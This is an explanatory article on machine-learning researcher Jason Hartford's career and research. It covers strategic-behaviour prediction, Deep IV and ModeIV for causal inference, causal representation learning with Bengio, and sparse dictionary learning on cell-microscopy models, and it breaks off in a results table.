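# Jason Hartford: career and research, from the University of British Columbia to Mila, Valence Labs and Manchester

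## From economics in South Africa to a PhD at the University of British Columbia

Jason Hartford is a South African machine-learning researcher who works on causal inference, the study of how to tell from data what effect a change would have, and on learning from scientific data such as microscope images. He studied statistics and economics at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, then moved to Canada and completed a PhD in computer science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2021. He then did a postdoc with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and in 2023 joined Valence Labs, the research arm of the drug-discovery company Recursion. Since October 2024 he has also held a fellowship at the University of Manchester.

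His Witwatersrand degrees include a BSc in mathematical statistics (2008) and a master's in economics (2011). He also took a diploma and later an honours year in computer science. He worked for the South African government, which he recalled had "huge data sets that no one was using" in *Meet the researcher*, an interview for Britain's Gen AI hub. He began reading about statistical approaches to machine learning, and the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* increased his interest. He lectured at Witwatersrand in 2013 and 2014, teaching microeconomics and econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use.

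Hartford first planned a doctorate in economics. He applied instead to a UBC programme that combined economics with computer science, under Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist who works on game theory, and in Canada he shifted fully to machine learning. UBC awarded him a master's in 2016 and a doctorate in 2021. His University of Manchester profile lists the doctorate as a "Doctor of Science", but the title page of his thesis, *Architectures and learning algorithms for data-driven decision making* (2021), is more reliable and gives it as Doctor of Philosophy.

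Hartford credits economics with his taste in problems. In that field, he told the interviewer, "you tend to only really care about causal questions", and he believed in their importance before he properly understood how causal inference differed from ordinary machine learning. He also writes in the acknowledgements of his thesis that he "barely understood the basics of causal inference" until Matt Taddy and Greg Lewis hosted him at Microsoft Research, where he interned in 2016 and 2017. Leyton-Brown co-authored the work behind every research chapter of the thesis, and ML Anthology's *Hartford, Jason S* lists a later joint paper from 2022.

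### Predicting how people play games

Hartford's first substantial result, which came before his causal work, was on predicting how people behave in strategic games. People in experiments don't play with the perfect rationality that game theorists often assume, so behavioural economists had built models of how real people choose, using features that experts designed by hand. In his master's thesis, *Deep learning for predicting human strategic behavior* (2016), and in a conference paper with James Wright and Leyton-Brown, Hartford tried to learn such a model from data alone.

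In these simple games, two players each pick an action at the same moment, and a pair of tables gives each player's payoff for every combination. The order in which the tables list the actions has no strategic meaning, but it affects the output of an ordinary neural network, which also accepts only tables of one size. Hartford's network keeps a whole table at every internal unit. Each unit multiplies each table from the previous layer by a single number, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function, so the number of adjustable weights does not grow with the size of the game. These units alone would compute each cell without using the other cells in the table, so further units copy the largest value in each row and column back into the table, which lets later layers compare a payoff with its alternatives. The last step converts row totals into probabilities, which predict the share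 of people who choose each action. Optional extra layers model a player who reasons about what the opponent will do, and about what the opponent expects in turn.

The data came from nine laboratory studies that paid people according to how they and an unseen opponent played. Every version of the network with at least two hidden layers predicted held-out choices significantly better than the previous best model, which combined noisy choice, limited steps of reasoning about the opponent and four hand-made features. The improvement was considerably larger than the earlier one from adding those features.

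Surprisingly, the best version had no layers for reasoning about the opponent. Adding them improved the fit to the training games but worsened it on new ones. The rest of the network is flexible enough to capture the effects of such reasoning, so the data cannot show whether people think about their opponents, and Hartford does not conclude that they don't. The architecture also cannot express some useful operations, such as identifying an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does.

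He later worked with Devon Graham, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Leyton-Brown to generalise the symmetry idea to any table whose rows and columns have no natural order, such as film ratings by user. They proved that a layer that respects this symmetry can have only four distinct weights and a constant, however large the table.

### Causes, confounders and instruments

The other half of the thesis addresses a different way that prediction can fail. *Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with an airline setting its fares. More people want to fly around holidays, and fares go up, so the airline's records show high fares alongside high sales. If the airline set fares using a model that fit those records perfectly, it would raise them without limit.

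The airline needs to know a causal effect, which is how much an outcome changes when somebody deliberately changes a possible cause, rather than how much the outcome differs when the cause happens to differ. The holidays are a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (the fare) and the outcome (sales), so the correlation between them is misleading. An analyst with a calendar can account for holidays by comparing fares within each season. A large conference is harder to account for. It also raises both fares and sales, but it may not appear in the records, which would make it a latent variable, a quantity that affects the data but that nobody measured directly.

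One remedy is to set fares at random for a while, but this is expensive and annoys customers. Another is to find an instrument, a variable that shifts the supposed cause, affects the outcome only through it, and is unrelated to the confounders. The cost of fuel is a candidate because it changes fares but does not normally affect passengers' bookings in any other way.

Suppose, for example, that a rise in fuel costs leads the airline to add 10 to its fares, and it then sells 20 fewer tickets. If fuel affects sales only through fares, the effect of the fare is −20/10, or −2 tickets per unit of fare. Now suppose that in December fares are 50 higher and the airline sells 100 more tickets. A naive comparison gives +2 tickets per unit, which has the wrong sign because the higher fare lost the airline 100 sales while holiday demand added 200.

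Researchers can use the data to confirm that fuel costs affect fares. The other two conditions are matters of judgement, and Hartford gives an example of how each could fail. If many passengers are oil traders, who may fly more when oil is expensive, fuel costs also affect sales in a way that doesn't depend on fares. COVID-19 lowered both fuel costs and demand for flights, so during the pandemic the instrument and the outcome shared a cause.

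### Deep IV

Economists usually carry out this calculation by two-stage least squares. They fit a straight line that predicts fares from fuel costs, then a second that predicts sales from the predicted fares. The method is efficient, but it assumes that the relationships are straight lines and that every customer is equally sensitive to price. More flexible versions existed by 2016, but the analyst had to choose the permitted curve shapes in advance, and the computation became unmanageable with more than a handful of variables. Taddy and Lewis thought machine learning might help. Hartford proposed the neural-network solution, wrote the code and ran the experiments.

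Write *t* for the treatment (the fare), *x* for what the analyst observes about each case (the season, the customer), *z* for the instrument and *e* for every unobserved influence on the outcome *y*. The model is

y = g(t, x) + e

Here *g* can be any continuous function, and *e* may be correlated with the fare. The restriction lies in the plus sign: a conference must bring the same number of extra passengers whatever the fare is. Averaging both sides over all the cases that share the same *x* and *z* gives

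E[y | x, z] = ∫ g(t, x) dF(t | x, z)

where F(t | x, z) is the distribution of fares at a given season and fuel cost. The error has dropped out because it averages zero and the instrument carries no information about it. (If the average error differs between seasons, the equation recovers *g* plus a seasonal term. That term is the same at every fare, so a comparison between two fares is unaffected.) The analyst can estimate the left-hand side and F from the records, and the task is to work backwards to *g*.

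Deep IV does so in two stages. The first network takes the season, the customer and the fuel cost, and outputs a probability distribution over fares as a blend of bell curves. The average fare would not be enough when *g* is curved. For example, if *g* were the square of the fare, and fares were 90 or 110 with equal odds, the average of *g* would be 10,100, but *g* at the average fare would be 10,000.

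The second network estimates *g*. For each record, the procedure draws fares from the first network's distribution, feeds them to the second network, averages the predicted sales and compares that average with actual sales. Training adjusts the second network to shrink the squared gap. The network never receives the fare the airline charged in that record, which protects the estimate because the conference influenced that fare but not the drawn ones.

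In training, the gradient, which the optimiser uses to change the weights, is a product of two averages over fares, so an unbiased estimate needs two independent sets of draws. Hartford and colleagues also tried an objective that needs less computation and squares the gap for each single draw. This is an upper bound on the proper objective. It adds a penalty for predictions that vary between draws, which pulls the estimated effect of the fare towards zero, and it is not guaranteed to converge to the right answer. In their tests on 20,000 examples, it still had the lowest average error, 0.32, compared with 0.39 for the unbiased version with 16 draws (a difference within the noise) and 0.48 with two.

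Perhaps the more useful contribution is a way to tune the networks. Each stage of Deep IV predicts something observable, so the analyst can score it on held-out data. Many researchers had believed that causal models could not be checked this way, since nobody observes what sales would have been at another fare. The check also guards against useless instruments. Without it, a powerful first network can memorise the actual fare in every record, which reduces the second stage to the naive regression. The scores only rank models against each other and do not show how far the best one is from the truth.

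The simulated tests used a more elaborate version of the airline example, with seven types of customer whose sensitivity to price changed through the year. Deep IV had the lowest error at every strength of confounding tested. An ordinary neural network did far worse than even two-stage least squares, including when the confounding was weak. In a harder version, the network received the customer's type only as a picture of a handwritten digit, so it had to learn a representation, which is the list of numbers a model computes from an input such as an image. With 20,000 examples, Deep IV's mean squared error was 0.32. The same architecture reached 0.20 when it learned from a simulated randomised experiment, and the difference is a fair measure of the accuracy lost by not having one.

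The group also applied Deep IV to real data from the search engine Bing, to estimate the share of clicks an advertisement loses when it moves from the first position to the second. Popular brands appear at the top partly because users are already looking for them, so position and clicks share a cause. Bing had randomly assigned advertisers to different scoring algorithms in past experiments, and the group used the identity of the experiment as the instrument. Over more than 20 million observations, a naive regression estimated a 70 per cent loss of clicks, while Deep IV estimated 12 per cent. The true figure is unknown, but the broad patterns matched an earlier study by Mathew Goldman and Justin Rao, who had built their instruments and categories by hand.

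Later work has mostly tried to change the first stage. Estimating a complete distribution takes a lot of computation and is unstable when the treatment has many dimensions, and every error in the first stage carries over to the second. Kernel methods from 2019 avoid estimating the density and have better theoretical support, but they rely on features the analyst chooses beforehand. Also in 2019, Andrew Bennett, Nathan Kallus and Tobias Schnabel trained two networks against each other. One is trained to estimate *g*, and the other to find any function of the instrument that still predicts the remaining error. Other estimators learn the features with neural networks and keep both stages as plain regressions.

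The 2017 version also lacks error bars. The 2016 preprint, *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues), had offered two ways to quantify uncertainty, but the 2017 version left the matter to future research. This is a real weakness in a method meant to guide policy, but people have still used Deep IV. Microsoft's EconML software library supports it, and a tutorial in Towards Data Science applies EconML's version to the effect of Israeli checkpoints on Palestinian workers.

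### When some of the instruments are invalid

None of these estimators works if the instrument is bad, and good instruments are rare. Economists who study the effects of prison use the random assignment of trial judges, since some judges imprison more readily than others. This method fails if the same judges also impose fines that nobody recorded. Epidemiologists use genetic variants that raise body weight to study its effect on heart disease, which fails if a variant also affects the heart in some other way. But both fields have many candidate instruments, one per judge or per variant. Hartford, Victor Veitch, Dhanya Sridhar and Leyton-Brown took advantage of this in *Valid Causal Inference with (Some) Invalid Instruments* (2020), which appeared at a conference in 2021 and forms the last chapter of the thesis.

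Their method, ModeIV, computes one estimate of the effect from each candidate instrument. The analyst chooses V, the minimum number of candidates she believes are valid. ModeIV then finds the narrowest interval that contains V of the estimates and returns the average of those inside. Suppose five instruments give 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 3.5 and 0.4, and V is 3. The narrowest interval runs from 1.9 to 2.1, so ModeIV returns 2.0. A plain average of all five gives 1.98, which is close to 2.0 because the errors in the two bad estimates nearly cancel. If the 0.4 were 3.9 instead, the plain average would be 2.68, while ModeIV would still return 2.0.

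Valid instruments all estimate the same true effect, whereas invalid ones have no particular reason to agree. Hartford adapts Tolstoy to make the point: "All happy instruments are alike; each unhappy instrument is unhappy in its own way." Fernando Hartwig and colleagues had already used the idea in genetics in 2017, for effects that are linear and identical for everyone. ModeIV drops both restrictions. It looks for agreement separately at every combination of treatment and personal characteristics, and it works with any valid instrumental-variable estimator, so someone who objects to Deep IV can use a different one.

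The method fails when too many invalid instruments agree on the same wrong value. If two valid instruments give estimates of 2.0 and 2.1 and three invalid ones each give 3.5, the method returns 3.5, and the output shows no sign of the error. This is plausible in genetics, where several variants could act through one unwanted pathway. Formally, at least V candidates must be valid, and fewer than V invalid ones may agree on any one wrong value, so a valid minority can be enough in principle. Hartford still advises using the method only where a majority is plausibly valid, because the estimates are curves, and the curves of invalid instruments cross by chance at some treatment values.

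The group tested ModeIV on a simulated genetic study with 100 candidate instruments and 400,000 people, in which the treatment's effect varied from person to person. One of the comparisons was an earlier method from *Confidence Intervals for Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments using Two-Stage Hard Thresholding* (Guo, Kang and colleagues, 2016). That method chooses the valid instruments by a vote among the candidates and assumes a single linear effect for everyone. The table gives the prediction errors.

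| Method | 50% valid | 70% valid | 100% valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep IV, given only the valid instruments | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| ModeIV, with V at half the candidates | 0.037 | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| Plain average of all the estimates | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Deep IV, given all the instruments | 0.099 | 0.149 | 0.025 |
| Guo and colleagues | 0.089 | 0.073 | 0.072 |

ModeIV's results stay close to those in the first row, which no analyst could achieve in practice because they require knowing which instruments are valid. The plain average also does surprisingly well here, but it has no guarantee. ModeIV protects against invalid instruments, but when every instrument is valid, as in the last column, using them all is better.

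The comparison with Guo and colleagues needs some care because the simulation breaks their assumption of a single effect. Their method still recovered the average effect accurately. ModeIV overestimated the effects by about 0.045, on a scale where the true values run from −0.3 to 0.3, and its nominal 90 per cent confidence intervals contained the truth only about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who wants one average number from roughly linear data would do better with the older method. ModeIV is more useful for estimating how the effect differs between people, though its intervals are too narrow to trust there too.

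Two further conditions limit its use. With a yes-or-no treatment, each instrument typically reveals the effect only on the people whose behaviour it changes, so valid instruments can give different estimates. If all the candidate instruments share a common cause, the analyst has to control for the invalid ones as well.

*Bounding Causal Effects with Leaky Instruments* (2024) gives a range for the effect, instead of a single estimate, when instruments partly violate the assumptions that make them valid. Hartford had suggested a procedure for identifying the valid instruments as a useful next step. *Testing the Validity of Instrumental Variable Sets in Causal Additive Models* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of testing whether a set of instruments is valid when the effect is not constant.

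## Postdoctoral work with Yoshua Bengio at Mila

Hartford finished his doctorate in April 2021 and by that October was a postdoc at Mila with Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning. A University of Waterloo seminar notice, *Discovering Knowledge via Causal Inference and Representation Learning* (2023), still lists him there on 16 March 2023, about two weeks before he started at Valence Labs. He had turned to the problem of making causal claims about unstructured data such as images and text, which he "felt was really missing in causal inference" (*Meet the researcher*).

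Deep IV and the other methods in his thesis start from a table of measured treatments and outcomes. An image has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is a cause anyone cares about. Experimenters can often collect images and sensor readings cheaply, but they have to label them by hand or design features before a causal method can use them. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover the latent causal variables from the raw data instead.

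### Why data alone cannot settle the latent variables

Suppose that each observation *x* comes from a short list of latent variables *z* through a function *g*:

x = g(z)

For pictures of balls on a table, *z* could be the coordinates of each ball, and *g* would be the process that draws the picture from them. The task is to learn an encoder, a function that takes a picture and returns *z*, from the pictures alone. Researchers usually assume that *g* never draws the same picture from two different values of *z*, since otherwise the picture would not be enough to determine *z*.

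Even then the problem has no unique answer. For a single ball with horizontal position z₁ and vertical position z₂, an encoder might return z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ instead. A drawing process that undoes this mixing and then applies *g* produces exactly the same pictures. The same is true for any invertible map *a*, because g(z) equals g(a⁻¹(a(z))). More pictures don't help, since both versions fit all of them perfectly. But the difference matters to someone planning an experiment, because changing the first number in the mixed version while holding the second fixed moves the ball diagonally.

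Latent variables are identifiable if unlimited data, together with stated assumptions, determine them up to a known ambiguity. The ambiguity is usually order and scale, meaning that the data don't determine which coordinate comes first or whether the units are inches or centimetres. Most earlier guarantees required the latent variables to be statistically independent, or independent given something like the time of each observation. This requirement is awkward for causal work, where variables influence one another. It can fail even for bouncing balls, because if balls of different mass all start with the same momentum, the heavier ones move more slowly, so mass and speed are correlated.

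### Knowing how the system changes

*Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) replaced assumptions about how latent variables are distributed with knowledge of how they change. Hartford was joint first author with Kartik Ahuja, another Mila researcher, and the paper was a spotlight presentation at the 2022 ICLR conference.

Let *m* be the rule that takes the latent state at one moment to the state at the next. In the simplest case the learner knows *m* and sees consecutive pictures. She keeps an encoder only if applying *m* to its output for one picture gives its output for the next. Write a(z) for what the encoder returns when the truth is *z*. The test then becomes

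a(m(z)) = m(a(z))

so *a* must commute with *m*, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference. The main theorem is that every invertible map that commutes with *m* passes the test and no other map does. An ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, corresponds to a rule that leaves *z* unchanged. Every map commutes with that rule, which is why reconstruction alone puts no constraint on the representation.

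Suppose *m* adds 1 to *z*. Adding a constant *c* commutes with *m*, since both orders give z + 1 + c, so the learner can't determine the origin. Doubling does not commute with *m*, because it gives 2z + 2 in one order and 2z + 1 in the other. Some less obvious maps do commute, such as a(z) = z + 0.1 sin(2πz), which adds a small wave that repeats every unit, so one rule can leave many maps possible. If the system sometimes doubles *z* instead of adding 1, and the learner knows when, the only continuous map that commutes with both rules is the one that changes nothing. This is why a system that changes in several different ways is easier to decode.

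In practice, the learner rarely knows the rule. With only a list of candidates, the learner may mistake one rule for another. For example, if the step is known to be either 1 or 2, the learner can double every coordinate and conclude that a true step of 1 was a step of 2. Ahuja and colleagues prove that commuting maps and this kind of mistake are the only sources of ambiguity. Their theory also assumes an encoder that loses no information, and they left open how to train one and how to learn the rule at the same time.

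### Learning from sparse perturbations

The second paper, *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022), assumes the learner knows much less. It starts from the observation that many actions change only a few things. Lifting a coffee cup moves the cup and leaves the rest of the desk alone, even though many pixels in a photograph may change. The learner sees a picture before and after each perturbation, which adds an unknown amount *δ* to the latent variables. She knows that only a few of the variables changed, but not which ones or by how much.

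She trains an encoder *f* together with a guess *δ′* for each perturbation, and minimises the average of

‖f(x after) − f(x before) − δ′‖²

An encoder that always returned zero would satisfy this if the guesses were also zero. To rule that out, the guesses must together cover every latent dimension. If each true perturbation changes only one variable, each guess must also have a single non-zero entry.

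In the single-ball example, one perturbation moves the ball 3 to the right, so δ = (3, 0), and another moves it up by 2, so δ = (0, 2). The learner might guess (1, 0) and (0, 1). The proof first shows that an encoder with zero error must be a linear function of the true position plus a constant. Matching these guesses means that a step of 3 in z₁ must change only the first output, by 1, and a step of 2 in z₂ must change only the second, also by 1. The encoder must therefore return z₁/3 + c₁ and z₂/2 + c₂. The units and origin are wrong, but each output follows one true coordinate. The mixed encoder from earlier fails because the first perturbation changes both its outputs, by (3, 3).

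The theorem allows the latent variables to have any continuous distribution over the whole space, however strongly they depend on one another. This is its main advance over earlier work on sparse changes, which required the variables to be independent. The other conditions are stricter. The function *g* must be very smooth and must produce different pictures from different latent values, the learner must be given the number of latent variables, and every picture, or at least every small neighbourhood of similar pictures, must undergo the same set of perturbations.

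The proof also uses a technical condition to show that the encoder is linear. In 2021 the group conjectured that all sufficiently smooth (analytic) maps satisfy this condition, but the wave above is a counterexample. It is analytic and passes the test for a perturbation of exactly 1, yet it isn't linear. The theorem therefore needs the condition to exclude such maps. Perturbing the same variable by two amounts whose ratio is irrational, such as 1 and √2, would exclude the wave without the condition.

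Perturbations often change several variables at once. If they act on separate blocks of variables, and the learner can tell which perturbations share a block, the learner can separate the blocks but not the variables inside each one. Overlapping blocks can make it possible to separate individual variables too. Suppose there are two balls, and some perturbations change both the horizontal and vertical position of one ball at a time. The output for the first ball's horizontal position may then mix in its vertical position, but nothing from the second ball. Other perturbations move both balls horizontally, or both vertically. Alone, these would allow that output to mix in the second ball's horizontal position, but neither ball's vertical position. Only the first ball's horizontal position is consistent with both constraints. In the arrangement the group analysed, blocks of two variables require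 twice as many perturbations as single-variable changes do.

The experiments scored each encoder by its mean correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the outputs match the true variables up to order and scale. On simulated data with 6, 10 or 20 latent variables, the score was 0.99 throughout when each example underwent all the single-variable perturbations. When each example underwent only one, chosen at random, the score at 20 variables fell to 0.88 or 0.82, depending on the distribution. Perturbing overlapping blocks of two variables gave scores between 0.81 and 0.99.

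The group also used computer-drawn pictures of two to four balls, with one perturbation per picture. Scores were 0.975 to 0.994 when each perturbation moved one coordinate, but 0.86 to 0.93 when it moved two, even if the perturbations covered every possible pair. The results support the theory, but the group generated the data in all of these tests to suit the theorem's main assumptions.

### Objects, genes and cell types

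One of those assumptions fails when two balls look the same, because swapping them changes *z* but not the picture. Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-centric architectures enable efficient causal representation learning*, found that with *k* interchangeable balls the 2022 method scored at most 1/k. It scored 0.40, 0.25 and 0.21 for two, three and four balls, compared with at least 0.96 when each ball had its own colour. To fix this, they used a network that divides the picture into objects, applies the same encoder to each, and then identifies which object moved. The shared encoder learns about all the objects from every perturbation, so it needs *k* times fewer of them. The network recovered positions with scores of 0.98 or higher on flat shapes, and scored about 0.9 for position, colour, size and rotation together on rendered 3D scenes. The scenes had at most four objects,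 on plain backgrounds.

*DynGFN* (Atanackovic, Tong and colleagues, 2023), with Hartford as senior author, addresses a related problem in biology, where the variables are measured but it is not known which genes regulate which. Many methods for finding causal structure forbid loops, but genes regulate each other in feedback loops. DynGFN uses estimates of how fast each gene's activity is changing, so it can represent a loop as influence that plays out over time. It builds candidate networks one link at a time and learns to produce each in proportion to how well it fits the data, which gives a range of plausible networks instead of just one.

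Using data from human fibroblast cells, the group identified 81 five-gene networks that could explain the observations. DynGFN matched this set far better than the best competing method, with a divergence of 45 against 322 (lower is better). But the competing method's networks were on average slightly closer to an acceptable one, and DynGFN was only a little better than chance at identifying individual links. The number of possible networks grows so fast with the number of variables that the method is limited to small systems, and the group tested it on at most 20 variables. It also assumes that the data include every relevant variable.

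The third extension returns to latent variables. In *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations*, Layne, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) study cell types, which biologists can arrange in a family tree. They assume that the same latent variables affect a trait in every cell type, and that only a few of these effects change in strength along each branch. Their method penalises these changes, which favours encoders that don't mix the variables. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, according to the bibliography *Jason S. Hartford*.

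In simulations with one change per branch, the method scored 0.98. Layne and colleagues then used real gene activity from 43 cell types, hid five genes to serve as the latent variables, and simulated the trait. The score fell to 0.61, which they attribute largely to noise in the relationship between the visible and hidden genes. An ordinary predictor scored as low as 0.31. The proof requires at most one change per branch, which they consider unlikely in many applications.

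### Do the assumptions hold in real data?

The main objection to this line of work is that its guarantees depend on assumptions, and researchers have mostly tested their methods on data they generated to satisfy those assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge built a fairer test in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025). Their apparatus is a box with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarising filters and a camera. They set the brightness of red, green and blue and the angles of the two filters, so they know the true values of all five latent variables. An ordinary network trained on labelled examples can predict all five from the images, so the images contain enough information to recover them.

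They chose one method from each of three families, and none consistently recovered the inputs. One of the three, like the 2022 paper, relies on changes to one variable at a time, but it compares whole datasets instead of pairs. It scored 0.89 on images from a noiseless simulator of the box and 0.29 on the real images. Gamella and colleagues conclude from this gap that the method is highly sensitive to noise. They suggest this may be because it relies on detecting the changes to the latent variables, and may lack the statistical power to do so when the images are noisy. Most of the methods also failed on the simulated images, so noise does not fully explain the failures.

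They did not test any of Hartford's methods. But the 2022 theorem assumes that *z* determines the image exactly, which is not true of any real camera, so there is little reason to expect its guarantee to hold unchanged.

Hartford had raised the problem himself two years earlier, in the abstract of a March 2023 talk at the University of Waterloo, where he planned to discuss how to get beyond the "stringent assumptions" that guarantees of identifiability then needed. In the 2023 tutorial *Causal Representation Learning*, Sridhar and Hartford reviewed the field by its broad classes of assumptions and closed with the methods it would need for scientific discovery. The 2022 method, for example, learns from pairs of observations taken before and after a perturbation. Standard methods of sequencing a cell's RNA can't provide such pairs for the same cell, because they destroy it.

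## Extracting biological concepts from microscopy models at Valence Labs

Hartford's work at Mila had relied mostly on simulated data. He explains in *Meet the researcher* that he went to Recursion after his postdoc because biology produces unstructured data from real experiments. The company, based in Salt Lake City, has automated laboratories that disable genes in cells or add potential drugs to them, then photograph the results. Recursion (2023) says in its publicity that it can run up to millions of experiments a week.

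Recursion's research arm, Valence Labs, grew out of Valence Discovery, a Montréal company based at Mila that used deep learning to design molecules. Bengio was a scientific adviser to both Recursion and Valence Discovery. The University of Manchester dates Hartford's post as a Research Unit Lead at Valence Labs from 1 April 2023, before the lab existed. Recursion agreed to buy Valence Discovery that May for $47.5 million, and a Recursion quarterly filing dates the purchase to 16 May. On 26 July Recursion launched Valence Labs, which combined the acquired company with its own machine-learning research teams. Hartford probably joined Recursion in April and became part of the new lab when it formed. The Org, a directory of company staff, also lists him as a Senior Machine Learning Scientist at Recursion. It lists his unit at Valence Labs as Exploration & Extrapolation, and the unit's subjects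 as causal representation learning and active learning (choosing which data to collect next).

Large screens of perturbed cells suit his questions because the experimenters decide which cells receive which perturbation. Unlike airline fares, which depend on demand, the choice of gene to disable does not depend on the cell's condition. A difference between treated and untreated cells is therefore much closer to a causal effect. The main complication is the batch effect, a difference between experiments caused by laboratory conditions rather than the perturbation. The outcome is also an image, so researchers still have to work out what changed in it.

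### Masked autoencoders for cell images

Recursion's researchers first turn each picture into a representation, using a network called a masked autoencoder. They cut each 256-by-256-pixel picture into 1,024 patches, hide most of them at random and train the network to fill in the hidden ones. The usual share to hide is 75 per cent, according to *Self-supervised pseudo-colorizing of masked cells* (2023), which would leave 256 patches visible. The network needs no labels because the picture itself contains the right answer. After training, they average the network's internal outputs over all the patches to get one representation per picture.

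*Masked Autoencoders for Microscopy are Scalable Learners of Cellular Biology* (2024), by Oren Kraus and colleagues, compared these networks with classifiers trained on labels from the experiments. The masked autoencoders recovered known biological relationships better, by up to 11.5 per cent in relative terms.

Hartford and twelve co-authors followed this with *ViTally Consistent* (Kenyon-Dean, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model with 1.9 billion parameters, up from about 330 million in the earlier model, on 16 million varied images, selected to favour perturbations with consistent effects. To find which layer gave the most useful representation, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a representation. Layer 38 of 48 did best, perhaps because the last layers specialise in preparing to reconstruct the pixels. On this kind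 of test, the new model separated genetic perturbations 60 per cent better than its predecessor.

Scores like these need a baseline, because a network can do well on some microscopy tests without learning anything. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, tested whether models give similar representations to genes that the scientific literature links. Networks with random weights did about as well as several trained ones, including OpenPhenom, a public model from Recursion. The two large private models did much better, placing about 1.5 times as many of the known pairs among the most similar 5 per cent as any other model or baseline. This is good evidence that they learned something about cells, though one member of the group works at Valence Labs. Recursion has also not released the models, so the group could only use published representations for this one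 dataset.

### From similarity to concepts

Biologists can use these representations to measure how similar the effects of two perturbations are. But a similarity score reduces more than a thousand numbers to one, so it doesn't show how the cells changed. In *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) tried to break the representations down into concepts a biologist could recognise. Konstantin Donhauser did the work as an intern at Valence Labs, and Hartford was the last author.

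They used sparse dictionary learning, which describes each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ Wz

Here *x* is the representation of one picture, each column of *W* is a direction, and *z* lists how much of each direction to add. In the larger model, *x* has 1,664 entries. The group used 8,192 directions and allowed at most 100 non-zero entries in *z*. The entries of *z* are the features, and the group hoped each would correspond to one concept, such as "long, thin cells".

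The method relies on the superposition hypothesis that a network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions. If so, a single entry of *x* mixes many concepts and is hard to interpret alone, but each picture involves only a few of them. Researchers had already used this approach to extract readable concepts from language models. Those models learn from text, which people understand, whereas nobody has a list of the concepts to expect in a picture of cells.

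The usual tool, the TopK sparse autoencoder, uses a learned encoder to score all the directions in one pass and keeps the K highest. Donhauser and colleagues proposed Iterative Codebook Feature Learning (ICFL), which selects directions five at a time. It takes the five that best match *x*, finds the weighted combination of them that most closely reconstructs *x*, and subtracts it. It then repeats the process on the remainder, reaching the maximum of 100 features after 20 rounds.

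A small example with one choice per round shows why this helps. Here *x* is (4, 1), and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). Each direction's score is its dot product with *x*, which gives 4, 1 and 3.8. Choosing the top two at once gives (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which largely overlap. Choosing one at a time also starts with (1, 0), but subtracting 4 × (1, 0) from *x* leaves (0, 1). The scores are now 0, 1 and 0.6, so the next choice is (0, 1). The direction (0.8, 0.6) had scored well mainly because of its overlap with (1, 0).

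Either pair can reproduce *x* exactly, so the gain here is a less repetitive description. The example also exaggerates the difference, because a trained TopK encoder can learn weights that partly correct for overlap.

The group learns *W* by gradient descent. With *z* held fixed, each step changes *W* and a constant offset *b* to reduce

‖x − Wz − b‖²

ICFL has no encoder to train. If a direction matches some picture well enough, the selection step picks it and the next update improves it. Every 100 steps, the procedure also replaces one of each pair of nearly identical directions (cosine similarity above 0.9) with a random direction.

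### Whitening against unperturbed cells

Dictionary learning tends to use its features to represent whatever varies most, because that reduces the error fastest. In cell images, much of this variation is unrelated to the perturbation. In every experiment, for example, cells look different at different stages of division.

To deal with this, the group measures how the representations of unperturbed cells vary, then rescales all the data so that these cells vary equally in every direction. Suppose unperturbed cells have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and disabling a gene shifts the representation by 5 in the first and 3 in the second. After rescaling, the shifts are 0.5 and 3, so the second is now larger. This step, called whitening, makes the method not quite unsupervised, because it requires knowing which cells are unperturbed, though a screen records that anyway.

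Whitening mattered more than the choice of algorithm for keeping biological information. When Donhauser and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructions, ICFL and TopK gave similar accuracy with whitening, and accuracy clearly fell without it. Raising the number of non-zero features also improved accuracy, but by less.

ICFL's reconstructions were closer to the original representations than TopK's at the same sparsity, and its features were more selective, meaning that they were active for one label much more often than for others. When the group moved from the smaller masked autoencoder to the larger one, ICFL's features became more selective, while TopK's became less so.

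Without whitening, ICFL also left only 55 of its 8,192 features practically unused, compared with 7,640 for TopK. With whitening, the counts were 341 and 8,026. TopK autoencoders don't always leave so many features unused. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained them on Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells, and fewer than 1 per cent of the features were dead. The comparison is rough because the data and the definition of a dead feature differ, but it suggests that the TopK baseline was a poor fit for Recursion's data or needed more tuning.

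### What the features capture

The group used five classification tasks to measure how much information the representations hold and how much of it the sparse features keep. The accuracies in the table are for linear probes on the original representations from the larger model. The last column describes the results with ICFL's reconstructions instead. The training and test images came from different experiments in every task except the batch task.

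| What the probe identifies | Classes | Chance | Accuracy | Information after ICFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell type | 23 | 4.3% | 97.2% | Almost all kept |
| Experimental batch | 272 | 0.4% | 87.8% | Almost all kept |
| Gene partly silenced with siRNA | 1,138 | 0.1% | 51.6% | Partly lost |
| Gene disabled with CRISPR, strong effects only | 5 | 20% | 94.6% | Almost all kept |
| Functional group of the disabled gene | 39 | 2.6% | 32.1% | Partly lost |

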